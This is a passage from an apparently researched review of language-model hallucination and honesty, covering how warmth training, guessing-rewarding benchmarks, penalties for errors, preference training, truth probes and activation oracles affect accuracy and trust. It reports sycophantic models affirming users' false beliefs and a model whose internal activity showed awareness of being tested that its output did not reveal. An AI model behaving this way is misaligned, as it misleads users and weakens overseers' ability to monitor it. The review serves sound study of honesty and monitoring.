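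The difference was larger when messages were emotional. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', but when the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap was only 5.2 points. When the user added a false belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. In one example from the study's project page, a warm model failed to reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack and called coughing "an interesting response".

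Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training had therefore not damaged the models in general.
- Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
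- Three models trained on "cold" versions of the same replies stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. Their error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points.
- Telling three of the original models to be warm, with no extra training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The comparison with cold replies is the strongest evidence, since it used the same conversations and the same kind of training. But cold replies were also more direct and concise, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of warmth. The researchers suggest that warmth and tact often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one may learn the other. This resembles how models learn personas, picking up a speaker's style and opinions together. The study does not show that every method of making a model friendly has this drawback, and commercial developers may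 use more elaborate training that avoids it.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Many tasks have answers that a program can check, which removes the raters' biases. But the program can still reward guessing, depending on how it scores abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds under this scoring for any beliefs the model might have about the answer.

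A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

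| Threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 points for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's scoring guide gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

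Test scores influence a model indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, methods and which versions to release. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has a more direct effect. Its standard form also gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward does not favour admitting ignorance, as Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

### Stating the penalty in the question

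Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluation, in which each question comes with its scoring rule, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty that is not included in the prompt. With the rule included, a model could adjust when it guesses, as a student can when they know how an exam treats wrong answers.

Telling models how they will be scored can change which one looks better. On SimpleQA, with no scoring rule stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the ordinary test because it abstained so often, not because it knew less.

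They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it replies "I don't know". The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score when errors cost 1 point and the prompt states the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
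| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, although it reduced errors in all four models. The penalty reverses that decision even if the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, with an unstated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the prompt also improves the score without the check, which for GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

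In all cases but one, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, every model without the check had a negative average score, so it would have done better by never answering.

In other tests, models responded less to stated penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points. The subject matter may explain some of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' result, because a model may detect that it lacks an obscure fact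 more easily than it detects a mistake in its own reasoning.

The most detailed criticism is that a high abstention rate can reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

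Missing information about their own accuracy was only part of the problem. Moon showed the models their own answers, gave them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46, but on ordinary questions it abstained only 3 points more often at the higher threshold than at the lower one. None of these models is close to the frontier, and Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models respond better.

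Ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so even a model that followed every confidence threshold would not solve the problem for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained ignores useful hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Rewarding honesty in training

Post-training has also often reduced falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and they count RLHF among the methods that help. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, though mostly because it abstains more. A reward that penalises errors can directly encourage abstaining.

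Mohamadi and colleagues trained models by giving them 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems, with scores calculated from the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
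| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by only one point, so most of the new abstentions were on problems the model would have got wrong. A penalty of 10 removed about three correct answers for each wrong one it prevented, which is worthwhile only when errors are very harmful. With a penalty of 20 on logic puzzles, a smaller model learned to abstain on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and similarly found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

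This approach may work less well for factual questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with penalties for errors on trivia and found no consistent gain, although they used a small training budget. Training a separate model to decide which answers to release worked better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, it still scored worse than always abstaining.

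Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One method charges it the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected charge is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c equals p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% has an expected charge of 0.21, while stating 90% has one of 0.57. This reward has to accompany one for correctness. Otherwise, as Kalai and colleagues point out about calibration in general, a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each and be perfectly calibrated.

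Training models to state their confidence has had mixed results so far. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way did as well as theirs when errors carried no penalty, but worse when errors were penalized. Moon tried to train the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to state calibrated confidence. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% as their confidence for about 99% of their answers, which reduced their overconfidence but hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run.

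Learned abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words".

### Calibration before and after post-training

GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely after reinforcement learning than before, but that comparison does not show which kind of training caused the change. Moon could compare training stages because the developers of four open models had published intermediate versions. The first version of each model had learned from example responses, and the second had also learned from preferences between responses.

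Moon measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions by subtracting each model's accuracy from the average probability it gave to its chosen answer. Overconfidence rose in all four models between the two versions, by an average of 9.3 points. Accuracy fell by only half a point. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it does not cover the whole effect of post-training.

The models' confidence had mostly become more extreme, but they could still tell stronger answers from weaker ones. Suppose a model gives two options 70% and 30%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds makes them 49 to 9, which raises the first option to 84%. The model still prefers the same option, and its answers stay in the same order of confidence. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2 recovers the original 70%. Researchers call this divisor the temperature and choose it using questions with known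 answers.

After Moon adjusted each model's temperature, the preference-trained versions were about as well calibrated as the earlier ones. The two versions also differed by less than 2 percentage points in the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Preference training had therefore damaged calibration while preserving most of the information about which answers were right. Developers can use that information to filter answers or decide when the model should search, but a user who reads only the reply cannot see it.

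## Whether models represent truth internally

A model's probabilities can contain information about which of its answers are right, even when its replies do not show it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether models represent truth in any stronger sense.

### The case that models disregard truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the term to chatbots in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which restates a case they made in 2024. They argue that a chatbot only produces humanlike text and that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They also see little reason to think that its outputs are "connected to any kind of internal representation".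 In their view, a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is right.

"ChatGPT is Bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) accepts that a true sentence is often a likelier continuation than a false one, because people are right more often than chance. But human bullshitters also say many true things, so accuracy alone does not show that a model isn't bullshitting. The paper calls bullshit "soft" if the speaker is indifferent to truth, and "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what they are doing. It argues confidently that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit, which would require it to have something like intentions.

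In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) defines a model as bullshitting if it responds to a factual question without first assessing whether its response is true. Fisher argues that models can bullshit in this sense but can avoid it with suitable guardrails, so the description may apply to only some systems.

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but their justifications reflected patterns of language, while people referred to outside facts, past events and experience. He calls it "epistemia"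 when an observer cannot tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

Epistemia is a mistake that readers make. Quattrociocchi also claims that the models themselves cannot represent truth at all. His experiment gives that claim limited support, because a model's written justification doesn't necessarily describe how it produced its rating.

### Why a representation of truth would help prediction

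Suppose a story begins with children who say they are going to eat the biscuits in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten all the biscuits. The next sentence will probably describe an empty tin, and a model that represented only what the characters believe would predict it badly. Most stories depart from the real world in only a few ways, so learning one account of the world and a list of exceptions for each story takes less capacity than learning a separate version of reality for every story.

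A simpler pattern in the training text might also be enough to lead a model to represent truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, describe controlled experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues on how representations of truth emerge. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict a text better if it registers whether the statements so far have been true or false.

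Neither argument shows that a given model has learned such a representation, and their predictions differ somewhat. The biscuit story suggests that a model would represent what is true, regardless of what anyone believes. Ravfogel's pattern could instead produce a representation of the kind of text the model is reading, which would match the truth only where the text that comes next is truthful.

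### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for a representation of truth by training probes on questions with known answers, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. In a good set of yes-or-no questions, "yes" is correct about as often as "no". Otherwise, a probe could score well just by detecting the word "yes". Lampinen and colleagues, for example, balanced their set by having a language model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became correct, then filtering the results by hand.

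The researchers then run the model on each question and answer, and record its internal activity at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. This gives a list of numbers, or activations, h₁, h₂ and so on. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and computes

P(answer is correct) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b = −0.3, the sum is 0.8 and the probability is 69%. Training adjusts the weights and b until the probabilities fit the known labels. The model itself does not change. Together the weights define a direction in the model's activity, and the further an answer lies along that direction, the more likely the probe considers it to be correct.

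Finally, the researchers test the probe on questions they held back. Success on similar questions shows that the activity contains information correlated with truth, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. To test that, researchers have to shift the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the answers change.

### Probes and answers compared

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with the results of probes on the same models' activity. When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, one model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while a probe favoured "no". Some researchers had taken such cases as evidence that models lie. The paper tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old, on three sets of two-option questions. The table shows the percentage correct.

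| | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes did better than the models' answers in every comparison, but a probe and a model can disagree for several reasons. Liu and colleagues called a disagreement "deception" only if the probe was confidently right and the model's answer confidently wrong, and they did not use the word to imply intent. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In disagreements on the other datasets, either the probe or the model usually had low confidence. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, and the models' answers were better on some questions. Averaging the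 two beat the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. For GPT-J on SciQ, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%.

The comparison also favoured the probes, which had trained on labelled examples while the models had answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4 points on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ. Part of the gap between what a model represents internally and what it answers therefore reflected a poor way of asking. On CREAK, where the gap was largest, the models' answers without fine-tuning were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results.

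### What else a probe might read

A probe learns whatever feature best separates the examples labelled true from those labelled false. Suppose that most people are right about 950 of the 1,000 claims in a test. A probe that detects only whether people generally believe a claim will score 95%, and a very good truth probe could get the same score. The belief probe can be told apart only by the other 50 claims, all of which it gets wrong. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, in their critique of lie detectors for language models, raised the general problem that such methods may not accurately identify what a model "believes", particularly on material unlike the training examples.

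Human labels have a further limit, since they record what people think is true. Some researchers therefore tried to find a model's knowledge without labels. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a rule of logic. If "yes" has a 90% chance of being the right answer to a question, "no" should have 10%. CCS trains a probe that gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two answers, and for each question minimises

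[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe could otherwise minimise the first term by giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero using any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains the letter q. Such a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the question has a q, and the reverse if it doesn't. The proof shows that these probes are possible, but experiments were needed to test whether training finds them.

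Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two standard methods of finding structure without labels had classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but the added words reduced their accuracy to chance (50%). The two standard methods had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed", as had many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

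A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly positive or negative opinion of the review. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the affected questions.

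Plots of the model's activity showed that the information about the reviews was still there but less prominent than the distraction. Labels help with this because a random word cannot match them, but they don't help with features that do, such as common belief or the opinion of a well-informed character. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will also have difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

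### When the direction reverses

Lampinen and colleagues found that a truth direction can reverse within a single conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They first trained a probe on factual questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of the real answer, and showed it a few examples. The table gives the percentage of the model's own answers that were correct in this conversation and two later ones.

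| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After talk about consciousness | After talk about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

A model that guessed on yes-or-no questions about general facts would get about half of them right. To score as low as 11.8%, a model has to use information about the right answers.

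After a few examples, the answers reversed, and false answers lay further towards the "factual" end of the internal direction than true ones. The direction this probe used was therefore not a fixed marker of truth. It may mark something closer to "the answer that is appropriate here", which matches the truth in ordinary use because post-training encourages true answers.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the true answer in both. They then replayed two written conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The new probe still separated true answers from false ones on general facts, but it reversed on the topic of each conversation. The chakra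 conversation is clearer evidence that the direction moved away from the truth, because whether any model is conscious is disputed.

Further tests suggest that the model was playing a role rather than losing or revising its knowledge. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. When the user asked for a critical review at the end of the chakra conversation, and the scripted model criticised its own replies, the direction moved part of the way back. Science fiction stories that the model had apparently written on request had much less effect. This fits the idea that a model learns many personas in pretraining and can represent a persona's claims as correct while speaking as that persona.

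The reversals also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Greater capability may make such probes less stable, although the smaller model may just have been worse at following the conversation. The study covered few conversations and did not establish the mechanism.

These results limit how well a probe can work as a lie detector. A developer who checked the second probe on general facts during the chakra conversation would have found that it worked, even though it was misclassifying the claims that mattered. Changing the model's activity is no more reliable. Lampinen and colleagues found that changing it along one direction pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same change pushed the model towards "no" on questions about chakras, although the effect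 stayed the same in the consciousness conversation. Telling a model who is asking seems to disturb a truth direction much less than giving the model a part to play, since the probes in the study of user identities were about equally accurate for every identity.

### Training on a model's own judgements

Even an imperfect probe can be useful. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a model makes fewer errors after training on claims that a probe of its own internal activity classifies as true. The researchers asked three models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split each text into separate claims and used a probe on the model's middle layers to filter out those classified as false. They merged the remaining claims into a new text, or substituted a refusal if none remained, and then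 fine-tuned each model on its own new texts.

The comparison conditions included training on the reference texts, on the model's own texts after an outside checker had removed unsupported claims, and on the model's own texts with a random selection of claims kept. The table shows the percentage of claims that were supported when Mistral 7B later wrote about new subjects.

| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
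|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Reference texts | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Own texts, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Own texts, filtered by the outside checker | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Own texts, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The probe's selection gave the best result for all three models and all three kinds of text, although its lead over the outside checker ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points. This is surprising because the checker's filtered texts contained fewer errors. The researchers suggest that familiarity matters more, because training a model to state facts it has barely learned may encourage it to make claims about other unfamiliar things. Two findings fit this explanation: the probe's advantage was generally largest for the subjects that appear least often in a large collection of web text, and the claims that only the probe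 accepted were shorter and less detailed.

Much of the improvement had nothing to do with truth. For Mistral's biographies, keeping claims at random produced about half of the total gain, partly because the model learned to write less. Its average biography shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11. Multiplying these figures by the percentages in the table gives roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims before training, and 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported claims afterwards. The model became much more reliable by leaving out most of what it had previously said, including many true claims. It also refused 29% of requests, up from about 1%.

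The study calls the probe's outputs the model's "beliefs", but they may be closer to estimates of what the model has learned well. For one model, Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the reference biographies, which came from Wikipedia. A probe that detects truth should not do this, though one that detects familiarity might if the claims were more detailed than anything the model had stored. The outside checker supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the final texts, so any systematic errors it made would affect the whole comparison.

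### Measuring how much the answers vary

Semantic entropy is a way to estimate uncertainty from a model's answers alone. Like Nakkiran and colleagues' measure of confidence, it relies on asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning, usually by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. But it uses the sizes of all the groups, not just the largest. If a share p of the answers falls into a given group, the semantic entropy is

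−Σ p ln p

with the sum taken over all groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread out. The table shows four invented sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer ten times | 0 | 10 |
| The same false answer ten times | 0 | 0 |
| A true answer six times, one false answer four times | 0.67 | 6 |
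| Ten different birthdays for one person | 2.30 | 1 at most |

The method works well for facts that a model has not learned and has to guess. DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A program could withhold the answer or start a search when the score is this high.

The method misses consistent errors because it measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. If a model always replies that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, its entropy is zero, the same as for a fact it knows perfectly. Imitative falsehoods are often consistent in this way. Methods based on repeated sampling also miss many errors that follow from an earlier mistake in the same answer, as discussed in a later section. Sampling more answers does not help in these cases, because the new answers will agree too.

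A probe can in principle detect an error that a model makes consistently, because the model's internal activity may differ between a popular myth and an established fact even when its answers are equally consistent. But the probe has to be trained on examples where popular belief differs from fact, and it will then have the problems with context that Lampinen and colleagues found.

### Translating activity into text

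A probe tests for one property that researchers chose in advance. Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles worked in settings unlike their training, and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests for hidden behaviour in a model.

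*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which do not require a list of questions. Each autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other estimates h from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the estimate. This should favour informative descriptions, because h is harder to estimate when the description omits something important.

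Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods. So a model can represent something about its situation that its replies do not reveal. This evidence concerns particular pieces of information and does not establish a general representation of truth.

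The descriptions can also be false. The training objective rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not each statement in it is accurate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the autoencoders' descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of such claims does not fall with training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles. Their changes to the training improved the oracles' capabilities only marginally. They also point out that evaluation is difficult because an oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations. It could then answer a question from that text without revealing anything about how the model had processed it.

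Readers also get little help in deciding which descriptions to trust, because an oracle's answer is plain text with no sign of how certain it is (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, 2026). Asking the oracle to state its confidence may not solve this. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in a model's activity linked to its written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction linked to correctness.

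Developers are nevertheless starting to rely on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Full explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on it for models in use. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

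### Which versions of the claim survive

Some models' outputs connect to internal representations, so the general doubt that any do is wrong. Jin and Rinard's model represented its robot's position, and pushing Gemma's activity along a direction changed its answers. Probes also find information inside models that separates true statements from false ones, and Gemma could not have inverted its answers so reliably without it. Quattrociocchi's claim that models cannot represent truth is therefore too strong if it means that they contain no such information. He allows that a model can distinguish reliable claims by analogy with earlier patterns in language. A base model may well have learned the distinction this way, but a distinction learned from text can still track the truth.

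Nobody has found an internal marker of truth that stays the same in every context and determines what a model asserts. Under ordinary conditions, the directions researchers have studied in models' activations track truth, but they can reverse when the model takes on a role. A more stable representation may exist in a form that simple probes miss, but the evidence so far can be explained without one.

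Nothing in pretraining checks for truth, but current assistants are subject to some checks. Developers also train them on tasks whose answers are checked automatically, and a model with a search tool can compare a claim with a source before answering. Such a system may not be bullshitting in Fisher's sense. A model that answers twice and abstains when its answers disagree also assesses its answers in a way, though this method would miss an error the model makes both times.

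Whether a model cares about truth is a separate question that no probe can settle. Hicks, Humphries and Slater may be right that models have no concern for truth, but this does not imply that their answers fail to track it. A thermometer's readings track the temperature even though the thermometer has no concern for it. Epistemia also still applies as a description of readers, because people can mistake fluent text for knowledge whatever the model represents.

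## Why readers believe fluent answers

People who use a chatbot cannot see its probabilities or internal activity, so they judge an answer by how it reads, what they already know and anything they look up. How an answer reads influences them strongly, partly because it used to be a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the ease a person feels when taking in a text. Fluency has so far meant a quality of the text itself, but well-written text usually produces processing fluency in the reader. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) lists several ways to increase processing fluency that also make statements seem truer, including high colour contrast, concrete wording and rhyme.

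*Processing of veracity cues* describes the simplest experiment, in which Reber and Schwarz varied contrast by printing factual statements in black or yellow on a white background. Readers judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict and the black ones more often, whether or not the statements were true.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they encounter it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies of it with 31,184 participants. An earlier analysis of 51 studies found a moderate effect of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

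Relying on fluency to judge truth can be reasonable. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to show that processing fluency is a reliable cue if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. If someone reads 100 statements, 80 of them true, and later sees them again in a quiz, calling every familiar statement true will be right 80% of the time. If only half were true, familiarity would not help. Experiments also suggest that people rely on fluency less after it has misled them, but only if they find out they were wrong.

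### When good writing was evidence of knowledge

Readers also had reason to trust good prose because a clear, well-organised account of a subject took time and education to write, and people who knew the subject were more likely to manage it. If half of all writers on a subject are well informed, and 80% of the informed and 20% of the uninformed write polished text, then a polished text has an 80% chance of coming from an informed writer. If a writing tool raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, and polish is almost no evidence that the writer is well informed.

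A single language model is an extreme case because it writes about as well when it is wrong as when it is right. Readers can't tell from its style whether an answer is correct, so they have to rely on how often the model is right about that kind of question.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, observed such a change on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short-term jobs. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a one-click tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job. Employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured how closely each letter's keywords matched the job description. After the launch, the correlation between this match and an employer's decision to contact the applicant fell by 52%.

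The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. It fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Meanwhile, the correlation between being contacted and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not be the only cause of these changes. Either way, within a month employers stopped giving much weight to a cue that had become easy to produce.

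Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, they used word patterns in abstracts to identify papers probably written with a model's help. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among these papers, but a higher chance among the remaining papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

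This evidence is correlational, and researchers with weak results may use models more. The study counted writing as "complex" if it had long words and sentences, so it measured how learned a paper sounded, and such prose is often harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors may rely on authors' pedigree and institutions instead. That would replace one doubtful cue with another and, like the reputation scores, favour people who are already established.

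Besides fluency, people have fewer ways to judge a chatbot than a familiar source. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) reviews the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of problem. An employer can look up a freelancer's past jobs, but a chatbot's good record on capital cities and grammar is weak evidence that it knows an obscure birthday.

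### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much readers learn from a model's explanation of its answer. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then calculated the chance that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Readers' confidence gave 59% to 60%, and the models' own probabilities gave 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were right.

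Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, although the study's design may have exaggerated this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers may have expected them to do as well as usual. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a wide mix of strong and weak answers should have made that easier.

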